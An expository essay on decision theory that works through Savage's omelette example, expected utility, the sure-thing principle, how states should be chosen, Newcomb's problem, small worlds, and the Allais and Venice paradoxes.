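# Acts, states, consequences and utilities: the formal representation of decisions, and its use in modelling delegation to agents with different values

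## How a decision problem is written down

Decision theory studies how people and organisations choose, and how they ought to choose, especially when they are unsure what will result. The standard description of a choice has four ingredients: the acts open to the decision maker, the states of the world, which she doesn't control, the consequences of each act in each state, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each consequence is for her. Savage (1972) introduced acts, states and consequences with a small problem about an omelette in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954.

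A cook takes over an omelette after someone else has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and must either go into the omelette or go to waste. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
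| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Each column is a state, a full description of whatever the decision maker doesn't control and is unsure about. Exactly one state is true. Here only the egg is in doubt, so two states are enough. A set of states is called an event. With two doubtful eggs there would be four states, and the event "at least one egg is rotten" would contain three of them.

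Each cell holds a consequence, which is what results from an act in a given state, described in every respect the decision maker cares about. This is why the saucer is included. Consequences need not be limited to the decision maker's own interests. Savage's list of what they might involve includes money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God.

Each act is a row in the decision table. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If two acts have the same consequence in every state, Savage sees no point in treating them as different acts.

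### From the table to a ranking

The cook can't yet choose from the table alone, because the bowl is best if the egg is good and the bin is best if it is rotten. The cook also needs some idea of how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much better one breakfast is than another.

Savage's table has no numbers, so this example uses plausible ones. The cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9. A six-egg omelette with nothing to wash up has utility 100 and a ruined one has utility 0. Those two figures only set the scale's zero and unit. The other utilities reflect the cook's preferences. A five-egg omelette has utility 80, washing a saucer subtracts 5, and wasting a good egg subtracts 2.

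| Act | Good (0.9) | Rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Break into saucer | 95 | 75 | 93 |
| Throw away | 78 | 80 | 78.2 |

The last column comes from multiplying each utility by the probability of its state and adding up along the row. For the saucer that is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93. Write P for the probabilities, u for the utility function, and a(s) for the consequence of act a in state s. The expected utility of the act is then

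EU(a) = Σ P(s)·u(a(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. Expected utility theory tells the decision maker to prefer acts with a higher EU to acts with a lower one, and so to pick an act for which no other scores higher. If she knows which state is true, the rule shrinks to picking the best consequence in that column.

The cook should use the saucer, even though it isn't the best act in either state. Its utility is never far from that of the best act, whereas using the bowl is disastrous one time in ten. The term "expected" is slightly misleading, since no possible breakfast has a utility of 93. With the saucer, the cook will get either 95 or 75.

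With these utilities, breaking the egg into the saucer remains the best act as long as the probability of a good egg is between about 0.23 and 0.9375, so it doesn't need to be exactly 0.9. If the probability is higher, checking the egg isn't worth having to wash the saucer, and it is better to break it straight into the bowl. If it is lower, it is better to throw the egg away unopened.

The same arithmetic works for larger decisions. Thoma's *Decision Theory* applies it to the choice between staying at home and spending a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. The year on the boat has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of going is 110, so the decision-maker should go.

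Some hard choices don't fit a table with columns for states. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of whether to eat another slice of chocolate cake, which is hard mostly because the pleasure comes now and the harm later. A table with columns for times would represent this choice better.

### Where the scheme came from

The expected utility sum is much older than the decision table. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that a gambler should average the utility of the possible winnings, not the money itself. According to Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, the economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall accepted that an extra pound means less to the rich. But they rejected the averaging because they thought nobody could separate the utility of a prize from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling for it.

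Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" (published in 1931, after his death) how a person's choices between bets could in principle reveal both how strongly she believes things and how much she wants them. Economists almost entirely ignored the essay for twenty years. When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms about preference in 1944, they took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds.

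*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) describes how the statistician Abraham Wald, from 1939 on, treated statistical problems as problems about what to do. His model has a set of actions, a set of states of which one is true, a loss for each action in each state, and an experiment that gives the statistician some information about the true state. The saucer is such an experiment, and using it takes away 5 points. Part of Wald's motivation was practical. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that statisticians' tests of naval shells went on for thousands of rounds after any seasoned expert could have seen the answer, and Wald responded with a procedure that decides after each observation whether to stop or make another.

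Wald wanted solutions that didn't depend on having probabilities for the states in advance, so he favoured minimax, the rule of making the worst expected loss as small as possible. If loss is the negative of utility, a cook following minimax throws the egg away, because the lowest possible utility is then 78, against 75 for the saucer and 0 for the bowl. The cook would do the same if only one egg in a million were rotten. If loss is instead the shortfall from the best act in each state, the cook uses the saucer, again whatever the odds. Ignoring the odds seems a serious drawback, at least in everyday decisions like this one.

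Savage's 1954 book combined two lines of work, which Pawitan and Lee (2021) trace in *On rereading Savage*. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had derived personal probabilities from betting, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities from preferences over lotteries. Savage derived both at once by proving that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates ranks those acts as if by expected utility, with probabilities and utilities of her own. In a 1961 letter to de Finetti, quoted by Zappia, he wrote of Ramsey that "he anteceded me in the whole matter". The book's great success was in economics, although Savage wrote it to justify the standard methods of statistics on this new basis, which he admitted it had failed to do.

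### The sure-thing principle

Savage's second postulate is the one that lets us consider each state separately in the sum. He introduced it with the story of a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and considers the next presidential election relevant to how attractive the purchase is. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

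If a decision maker would prefer one act to another whether she knew that an event was true or knew that it was false, she should also prefer it when she doesn't know. This assumes that the choice of act doesn't affect the event, so the businessman's purchase must not affect who wins. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and thought that hardly any principle outside logic was so readily accepted. He also admitted that it seldom settles a decision. It doesn't settle the omelette example, because the cook would break the egg into the bowl if she knew it was good and throw it away if she knew it was rotten.

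The principle as stated refers to what somebody knows, but Savage's formal theory has no term for knowledge, so his actual postulate is slightly different. Pawitan and Lee reasonably object that the businessman example illustrates it poorly. The businessman compares two acts and reasons by dominance, where one act does at least as well as another whatever happens, whereas the postulate compares two pairs of acts. Pawitan and Lee explain the postulate with a race between three horses.

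| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, f and g both pay nothing, and f′ and g′ both pay $100, so that outcome gives no reason to prefer one bet to the other within either pair. If A or B wins, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ pays the same as g. Savage's postulate therefore requires anyone who prefers g to f to prefer g′ to f′ as well.

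This follows from expected utility. In the first pair, EU(g) − EU(f) = [P(B) − P(A)]·[u($100) − u($0)]. In the second pair, horse C adds the same amount to the expected utility of both bets, so the difference does not change.

People do break the rule. In two famous puzzles, named after Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, many people find it natural to make choices that seem to violate it. Savage's first reaction to Allais's puzzle went against his own theory, and he decided that the reaction was mistaken. Whether he was right to revise his reaction rather than the theory depends a lot on what one thinks the theory is for.

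### Three uses of the theory

Thoma distinguishes three ways philosophers have used decision theory. It can guide a choice, as when the cook fills in the table, does the sum and chooses the saucer. It can be used to judge a choice, perhaps long afterwards and by somebody else. It can also help to interpret behaviour, by working back from what a person did to what she must have believed and wanted.

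A cook who has always used a saucer out of habit chose rationally by the standard of expected utility, even though she never calculated anything. The theory could even be right as a standard but bad as advice, if most people get the sums wrong and would do better with a rule of thumb.

Savage mainly wanted the theory as a check on himself, to "police my own decisions for consistency". He compared it to logic, which also describes only roughly how people think but still helps them find their mistakes. He conceded that he couldn't really refute someone who said she was perfectly logical but the postulates weren't to her taste. He could only report that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and that on reflection one of the three preferences always went away. This is a modest defence, but a stronger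 one is hard to imagine. The standard is modest too, since it requires only that preferences be coherent, and a cook who enjoys washing up can meet it.

Keeping the parts of the table separate matters most when interpreting someone's choices. Beliefs are about states, values are about consequences, and the two together determine preferences over acts, so one observed act can have quite different explanations. Suppose two cooks both break the sixth egg straight into the bowl. The first has the utilities above but is 95% sure that the egg is good, which gives the bowl an expected utility of 95 and the saucer 94. The second thinks the chance is 90%, like the original cook, but dislikes washing up twice as much. For her, washing up lowers the saucer's utility by 10 points, which brings its expected utility to 88, against 90 for the bowl. A reliable neighbour then mentions that one egg in ten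 from that shop is rotten. The first cook, if she believes it, should switch to the saucer, while the second should keep using the bowl because she already assumed those odds.

This representation works only if the probabilities and utilities can be assigned independently. *Decision Problems*, a book chapter on how to frame choices, sets out two conditions that Savage's theory requires. The probability of a state must be the same whichever act the decision maker picks, because the single figure at the head of each column has to apply to every row. A consequence must also be equally desirable in whichever state it arises. Bradley adds that beliefs and desires must not influence each other. The economist Ken Binmore calls this condition Aesop's principle, presumably after the fox who decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them. A cook violates it if being hungry makes her more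 confident that the egg is good.

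## States of the world

The states in the omelette problem are obvious, because the egg is either good or rotten and nothing the cook does will change that. In most problems the decision maker has to work out the states herself, and if she chooses them badly, an absurd act can come out best in her calculations.

Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, gives four requirements for states. They must be mutually exclusive, so that no two are true together, and jointly exhaustive, so that one of them is true. Each state must fully determine how the decision maker's acts affect the things she cares about. Finally, the world must determine which state is true, and the decision maker must have no direct control over it.

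When states overlap, an expected utility calculation counts some cases twice. Suppose the cook has two doubtful eggs, each with an independent 0.1 chance of being rotten, and labels the columns "at least one egg is good" and "at least one egg is rotten". The probabilities are 0.99 and 0.19, which add up to 1.18 because both columns include the case of one good egg and one rotten one.

Leaving out a state is a more common mistake. Someone who bets on a race between two horses and forgets about dead heats doesn't know what her ticket is worth if the race ends in one. She has also given at least one horse too high a probability of winning, since her probabilities for the two add up to 1, leaving none for a dead heat.

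### How much a state has to settle

Savage set a demanding standard, that a state should leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". Thoma's boat example from the last section, where the only states are that the boat is seaworthy or that it isn't, doesn't meet it. Thoma calls the problem as she first presented it "hopelessly underspecified", because whether the boat is seaworthy doesn't settle how much money she will have during the year, which she also cares about.

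Adding more columns solves the problem in the boat example, but it may not help with a coin that nobody tosses. If a decision maker turns down a bet on a coin toss, a complete state would have to include how the coin would have landed, and there may be no fact about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that if "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, their probabilities don't add up to 1, and the expected utility sum breaks down.

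The philosopher David Lewis thought there was no fact about how such a coin would have landed, but he accepted that there is a fact about the chances, as *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains. A state can then specify how likely each consequence is under each act, rather than which consequence would follow. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a formula that uses such states. It first averages utility within each state, using the chances there, and then averages over the states. Suppose a bet is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the decision maker thinks the coin is fair with probability 0.8 and double-headed with probability 0.2. The bet is worth 5 in the first state and 10 in the second, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

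Even when a state determines the consequence of every act, the decision maker may not be able to work out what those consequences are. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) models people who can't tell which of several consequences an act has in some state. The most cautious of these people prefers an act f to an act g only if f has the higher expected payoff under every interpretation of the two acts. She may therefore fail to prefer f even when it does better than g in every state.

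### Paying a stranger to protect a car

The philosopher James Joyce gives an example in which the states depend on the act. A driver parks in a rough part of town, and a stranger offers to protect her car for a fee. She understands that the stranger will probably break her windscreen if she refuses. Suppose the fee is $10, a new windscreen costs $400, and utility equals money.

| Act | Windscreen broken | Windscreen unbroken |
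|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Don't pay | −400 | 0 |

Not paying dominates paying, because it leaves the driver $10 better off in each column, and its expected utility is higher whatever the probabilities are. By this reasoning, she should keep her $10. But the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody should ever pay for protection, however certain the damage.

The columns are wrong because whether the windscreen gets broken depends partly on whether she pays, which makes it a consequence rather than a state. The states should describe how the stranger, or anyone else who might damage the car, would respond to each of her acts, since she doesn't control that. There are four such states.

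| Act | Broken whatever she does | Broken only if she doesn't pay | Broken only if she pays | Unbroken whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 | −410 | −10 |
| Don't pay | −400 | −400 | 0 | 0 |

Not paying is still better in three of the four states, but in the second column it is worse by $390, so it no longer dominates. Write p for the probability of "broken only if she doesn't pay" and q for the probability of "broken only if she pays". Then

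EU(pay) − EU(don't pay) = 400(p − q) − 10.

If she thinks paying would not lead anyone to break the windscreen, q is 0, and she should pay whenever p is above 0.025. This matches common sense, since $10 is a fair price for removing a one in forty chance of losing $400.

The two-column table went wrong because "windscreen broken" meant something different in each row. It covers the first and second of the four states if she doesn't pay, and the first and third if she does, so no single probability at the head of the column could have been right for both rows.

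One could also keep the original two columns and use different probabilities in each row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this remedy to a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail. For each option, he should weight passing and failing by how likely they are given that he chooses it. Richard Jeffrey's theory, the best-known rival to Savage's, does this for every decision. Thoma finds it more elegant than Savage's solution, which requires states that don't depend on the acts. The car example shows that such states can be found with some thought, at least in simple cases.

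### Building states out of acts and consequences

Each of the four states in the larger table gives one result for paying and one for not paying, so it is a function from acts to consequences. The economist Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, constructs all states this way, following earlier work by Peter Fishburn and by David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker. He starts from a list of acts and a list of consequences, and defines the states as all the ways of assigning one consequence to each act.

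Savage defined acts in terms of states, whereas Karni defines states in terms of acts. Both use the same table, with a row for each act and a column for each state. Savage merges acts whose rows are identical, and Karni likewise merges states whose columns are identical.

States constructed this way are mutually exclusive, and they are exhaustive as long as the list of consequences is. Each state also settles the consequence of every act, because a state is just an assignment of one consequence to each act. With c consequences and a acts, there are at most c^a states, since each act can have any of the c consequences.

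A smoker deciding whether to quit has two possible acts, and each could lead to cancer or no cancer, so there are 2² = 4 states. Heckerman and Shachter point out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that the underlying facts could be far more detailed. For example, lung tissue might have infinitely many degrees of susceptibility to tar. But only four possibilities matter for this choice as described.

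The number of states grows quickly. Heckerman and Shachter also consider a doctor who recommends for or against a treatment. The patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover, so there are four possible consequences. Each state specifies which consequence would follow each of the two recommendations, which gives 4² = 16 states. They treat four of these as impossible, because in those states the patient makes the same choice about treatment whatever the doctor recommends, yet his recovery depends on the recommendation. That leaves twelve states, including some in which the patient takes the treatment only if the doctor advises against it.

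Karni's version of the omelette example has five consequences and three acts, which would give 125 states if every act could have every consequence. Most of these make no sense. Throwing an egg away can't produce a dirty saucer, for example. Only four states remain when each act is limited to its feasible consequences.

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | six-egg omelette | no omelette | no omelette |
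| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

Savage's good egg is s1 and his rotten egg is s4. In s2 and s3, inspecting the egg in the bowl and inspecting it in the saucer would lead to opposite conclusions, which can happen if the cook sometimes misjudges an egg. A cook who trusts both inspections completely gives s2 and s3 probability zero, which leaves Savage's two states. Karni therefore lets the cook judge whether inspection can fail, a possibility that the modeller rules out in Savage's table.

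The extra states can affect the choice. With the utilities from the last section and the bowl's chance of success still at 0.9, let x be the probability of state s2, in which the egg is good but the cook would wrongly reject it from the saucer. Savage's table has no column for this state. The bowl's expected utility is still 90, while the saucer's falls from 93 to 93 − 20x. The saucer is therefore better than the bowl only if x is below 0.15, which means that the cook would wrongly reject fewer than one good egg in six.

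Karni's table also loses Savage's distinction between throwing away a good egg and throwing away a rotten one. Karni merges the two because the cook never finds out which it was, and he holds that people must be able to observe and agree on consequences. But somebody who dislikes waste may well dislike it even when she never learns of it, and for her the two consequences are different. Anyone using Savage's approach must also decide how finely to describe consequences.

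### States that nobody can observe

Each of Karni's states is a list of what would happen under every act. The decision maker performs only one act, so she observes at most one entry on the list. Karni gives the example of a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can't find out how the same operation would have gone at another. Similarly, if the driver pays and comes back to an unbroken windscreen, she can't find out whether the true state is "broken only if she doesn't pay" or "unbroken whatever she does", so she never learns whether she wasted her $10.

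Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 studied how to estimate the difference in yield between crops when each plot can grow only one of them. They think the true state is unobservable in many, if not most, situations, and that the omelette example is unusual because the cook can look at the egg.

This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to measure beliefs by betting, as Ramsey did. A bet on "broken only if she doesn't pay" could never be settled, because no observation distinguishes that state from all the others. The difficulty applies to Karni, who insists that it must be possible to settle bets on events.

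This isn't a problem for the driver's decision, though. The formula above depends only on p − q, which is the chance that the windscreen survives if she pays minus the chance that it survives if she doesn't. She can estimate both chances from what has happened to other drivers. Two drivers could disagree about how likely each of the four states is and still agree on whether to pay.

### Newcomb's problem

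The driver needed states that don't depend on her act, but "depend" has two meanings. A state is causally independent of an act if performing the act has no influence on it. It is probabilistically independent if learning that she performs the act would not change how likely the state is. A state usually has both kinds of independence or neither. The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which a state has only the first, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

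The decision maker sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone or take both boxes. She knows that a reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. She also knows that the opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both.

| Act | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
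|---|---|---|
| Take opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under the causal reading these are acceptable states, because the predictor has already acted and nothing she does now can change the contents of the box. Taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more in either state, so it dominates, and causal decision theory recommends it.

Under the probabilistic reading, the states are not independent of the act, since taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor expected it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act she chooses, and again let utility equal money. Evidential decision theory calculates expected utility using the probability of each state given the act. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The theory therefore recommends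 taking one box, and would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The columns could instead describe whether the prediction is correct.

| Act | Prediction correct | Prediction mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates. The states are probabilistically independent of the act, because the predictor is 99% reliable either way, and the ordinary expected utility sum is higher for taking one box. But the states are not causally independent of the act, because once the prediction exists, her choice determines whether it is correct. Each table therefore satisfies only one of the two kinds of independence.

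Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses states of the kind that helped the driver. He calls them dependency hypotheses, and each describes whether and how the things the decision maker cares about depend causally on her acts. One is "the opaque box contains $1 million only if she leaves the other box". For the driver, the corresponding state was quite likely, because the stranger could wait to see whether she paid. Here the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so a causal decision theorist gives this state probability zero, and taking both boxes still dominates.

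People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even someone who leaves with $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes more realistic cases, in which a medical condition causes both an illness and some pleasant behaviour. The behaviour is the better choice by dominance, because avoiding it doesn't prevent the illness, but it has the lower expected utility when calculated with conditional probabilities.

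Some philosophers argue that causal and evidential decision theory agree even about Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells argues that the decision maker's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. If she already knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes.

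### When the list of states grows

So far the lists of acts and consequences have been fixed, but people often discover that they have left something out. One advantage of building states from acts and consequences is that it is clear how to revise the states after such a discovery. Karni shows that adding an act changes the states differently from adding a consequence.

Suppose the driver has so far considered two acts and two consequences, a broken or an unbroken windscreen, and then notices a car park round the corner. Parking there is a third act, so there are now 2³ = 8 states instead of four. Each old state splits into two, one in which the windscreen would be broken in the car park and one in which it wouldn't. Since this only adds detail to the old states, she can keep their probabilities and only has to divide each one between the two new states.

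Suppose that she has only the original two acts but realises that someone might steal the car. With two acts and three consequences there are 3² = 9 states. Four are the old ones, and the other five involve theft under at least one act. These five weren't part of any old state, so any probability she gives them must be taken from the old four.

Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call their rule for this reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person who learns that some states are false removes them and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism scales down the probabilities of the old states in proportion to make room for new ones. If the driver's old probabilities were 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.1, and she now gives theft a total probability of 0.2, the old states end up with 0.08, 0.64, 0 and 0.08, so the second is still eight times as likely as the first.

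This is a sensible default, but it won't always be right. Learning that thieves work in the area might convince the driver that the stranger really is guarding cars against them. That would change her view of what happens if she pays, and so the relative probabilities she gives the old states. More generally, Binmore (2017) suggests in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that a person who never worked through the implications of an event in advance may have good reason to think again when it happens, and could reverse her view of which of two other events is more likely.

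Binmore suggests keeping the probabilities of the old events and giving each new event a range. In his example, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in an unknown proportion. The decision maker has probabilities for "red" (1/3) and "not red" (2/3) but none for "white". The lower probability of "white" is the probability of the largest event within it that has an assigned probability. This is the impossible event, so the lower probability is 0. The upper probability is that of the smallest event with an assigned probability that contains "white". This is "not red", so the upper probability is 2/3. Binmore then evaluates bets using an average of the lower and upper probabilities, which he admits is "quite far from expected utility theory".

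### Small worlds

Nobody lists every state that could matter. Savage illustrated this with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its extreme would mean considering every possible future and choosing a complete plan that covers them all. Savage thought it "utterly beyond our power" even to plan a picnic or play chess in this way. His son quotes the remark in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) and takes it to mean that the axioms apply only in what Savage called small worlds.

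A small world is a simplified decision problem. Each of its states combines many states of the complete problem, which Savage called the grand world. The state "the egg is good" covers cases where the telephone rings during breakfast and cases where it doesn't, and the cook ignores the difference.

Savage worried that a simplified problem, which he called a "small world", could give different probabilities from the complete one. For example, someone might think rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow and be offered bets with taxi vouchers as prizes. A voucher is worth three times as much to her in the rain, so she is indifferent between one voucher if it rains and three if it stays dry. Anyone who treats a voucher as the same consequence in both states will conclude that she gives rain a probability of 0.75. Her choices between such bets could all be coherent, so nothing within the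 small world would reveal the mistake. To detect it, the description of the prizes would have to include how wet she would otherwise have got.

Thoma reports Joyce's view that a decision maker may rely on a small world, a simplified decision problem, to the extent that she is justified in believing that the complete problem would have the same solution. The two-column car table does not meet this condition. The omelette problem probably does, because breaking the egg into the saucer is the best act over a wide range of probabilities, and further detail about the shop or the weather is unlikely to move the cook's probabilities outside that range.

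Joyce argues that Jeffrey's theory generally passes the test if the decision maker correctly evaluates the acts and coarse consequences, whereas Savage's may not, since its recommendation can depend on how she divides the states. Thoma thinks the test may also be too strict. Deliberation takes time and effort, and a decision maker might reasonably use a small world even when she is fairly sure the full problem would have a different solution, as long as the act she picks is nearly as good.

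Binmore draws the much stronger conclusion from Savage's remarks that the theory is valid only in small worlds. He compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who insist on Euclid's geometry for a triangle drawn across the whole globe. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a small enough piece of ground, but not at that scale.

Savage's postulates require only consistency, and a person can be consistent and badly wrong, so Binmore asks why consistency should matter so much. Physicists, for example, continue to use quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own area. Binmore answers on Savage's behalf that consistency is a way to test one's gut feelings. The decision maker imagines each possible course of events, asks herself what she would believe in each, and adjusts these judgements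 until they are consistent. Her initial probabilities are the result of this process. Bayes' rule is then only bookkeeping, which saves her from remembering all the judgements separately.

This works only if she can consider everything she might learn. Binmore thinks that is hopeless in science or finance, where the important events are often ones nobody had examined properly, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Nobody would criticise Newton, for example, for failing to consider that speeds close to the speed of light don't simply add up.

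It isn't entirely clear how small a small world has to be. Binmore says that a game counts as one almost by definition, yet Savage used chess as an example of what we can't manage. Presumably Binmore is thinking of the rules, which determine every possible play in advance, and Savage of what a player can work through. Binmore himself defines a small world, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, as one in which it is feasible always to look before you leap. By that definition, chess is a large world for any human player.

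A defender of the theory can reply that decision makers don't need to look so far ahead. According to Karni, a person facing a particular choice can build a small world from the acts and consequences relevant to that choice, without making her beliefs consistent across every decision she will ever face. If she later discovers a new consequence, she can build a larger one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) likewise considers models of learning that allow for changes in the learner's concepts. The driver doesn't need to consider everything that could ever happen to her car before deciding whether to hand over $10.

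This seems a good answer for most everyday decisions, and Binmore doesn't really dispute it. He accepts that Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in all situations. The answer is weaker where the unforeseen matters a great deal, because under Joyce's test the decision maker has to judge whether the things she left out would change her choice, and she can't do that for things that have never occurred to her. She could add a column headed "something I haven't thought of" and give it a probability, but she couldn't fill in its cells, so it wouldn't be a state in Savage's sense.

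## Consequences and how finely to describe them

The person in the last section who values a taxi voucher three times as much in the rain can't treat "a taxi voucher" as one consequence. Savage, as quoted by Thoma, wanted the description of a consequence to cover "everything that might happen to the person", which would include getting wet. Joyce turns this into a test, by which a description is incomplete if the decision maker would prefer the consequence with some further circumstance to the same consequence without it.

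If a description of a consequence passes Joyce's test, it already includes every feature of the state and the act that matters to the decision maker. How much she values the consequence therefore doesn't depend on which state it occurs in or which act produced it, so the expected utility sum can use the same number for it wherever it appears in the table.

The test can only make descriptions longer. This is usually harmless, but it causes complications when people care about what might have happened but didn't. Thoma gives the example of Machina's paradox, in which someone prefers going to Venice to watching a film about Venice, and prefers watching the film to being bored. She can enter one of two lotteries, each with 100 equally likely tickets.

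| Lottery | Tickets 1–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | trip to Venice | bored at home |
| B | trip to Venice | film about Venice |

The lotteries differ only on ticket 100, and she prefers the film to boredom, so by the sure-thing principle she should choose B. Many people would choose A, because they wouldn't want to be reminded of Venice after missing the trip by one ticket. The obvious response is that the table's description of the film leaves out the near miss. "Film about Venice, after just missing the trip" is a different consequence from "film about Venice", and she can rank it below boredom without violating the principle. Thoma accepts this response, and it seems sound, since avoiding disappointment isn't irrational.

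### The Allais choices

Allais's puzzle has the same structure, but the prizes are sums of money. Allais used millions of French francs, and Thoma uses dollars. The decision maker chooses between Safe 1 and Risky 1, and then between Safe 2 and Risky 2.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 1 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
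| Safe 2 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 2 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take Safe 1 and Risky 2. Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same under both lotteries, so by the sure-thing principle those tickets shouldn't affect which lottery a person prefers. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets, so a person should take the safe lottery both times or the risky one both times.

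No utility function for money fits the common answers. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, Safe 1 has the higher expected utility only if u($5 million) is below 1.1, and Risky 2 does only if it is above 1.1.

Allais thought these answers were reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, report two explanations he gave. The first is that a prudent person has good reason to take a large sum that is certain, whereas in the second choice she will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. The second is that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it stands alone, as in Risky 1, than when it is added to an 89% chance of nothing.

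One can try the Venice response here too. Someone who takes Risky 1 and draws ticket 100 ends up with "nothing, after passing up a certain million". With Risky 2, the same ticket brings just "nothing", because she had no certain million to pass up. The two choices are then no longer identical on ticket 100, so the common answers don't violate the sure-thing principle.

This response requires a lot of regret, though. Suppose that getting nothing after passing up a guaranteed million has utility −r. Then Safe 1 is better than Risky 1 if u($5 million) is below 1.1 + 0.1r. If u($5 million) is 1.5, r has to be more than 4, so the regret must be over four times as bad as the loss of a million dollars. If u($5 million) is 1.2, r only has to be more than 1. The explanation is therefore much more plausible for people to whom the extra $4 million matters little.

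Baccelli and Mongin object that the new description is incomplete. Someone who takes Safe 1 and draws one of tickets 90–99 has passed up $5 million, and she may regret that as well. She has something to regret whenever the other lottery would have paid more on the same ticket. If she counts this regret in every cell, both choices involve exactly the same regrets, so if she minimises her largest regret, she will choose the safe lottery both times or the risky lottery both times. More sophisticated theories of regret have the same problem, except one that assumes a separate draw for each lottery.

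Disappointment explains the choices better, because it depends on how a prize compares with what the same lottery would have paid on other tickets. The average winnings are $1.39 million for Risky 1 and $0.5 million for Risky 2, so getting nothing is more disappointing with Risky 1. A theory of disappointment can reproduce Allais's pattern, but it makes the value of a sum of money on one ticket depend on the sums on the others, which the sure-thing principle rules out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither kind of theory can both explain the choices and preserve the principle.

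The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. He concedes that this may be "utterly unpractical" for regret, as Baccelli and Mongin claim. The disagreement seems to be partly about what the principle applies to. It fails for sums of money but might still hold for consequences that include everything people care about. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) discusses the philosopher Richard Bradley, who largely endorses redescription as a defence.

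Even if the defence works, it doesn't achieve much. The sure-thing principle still holds only because it no longer connects the two choices, so a person who took Risky 1 and Safe 2 would satisfy it too. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription from which the common answers follow.

### The emptiness objection

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with this strategy "no longer is zero the same as zero". If one may write any difference into a consequence, it becomes hard to say what would break an axiom.

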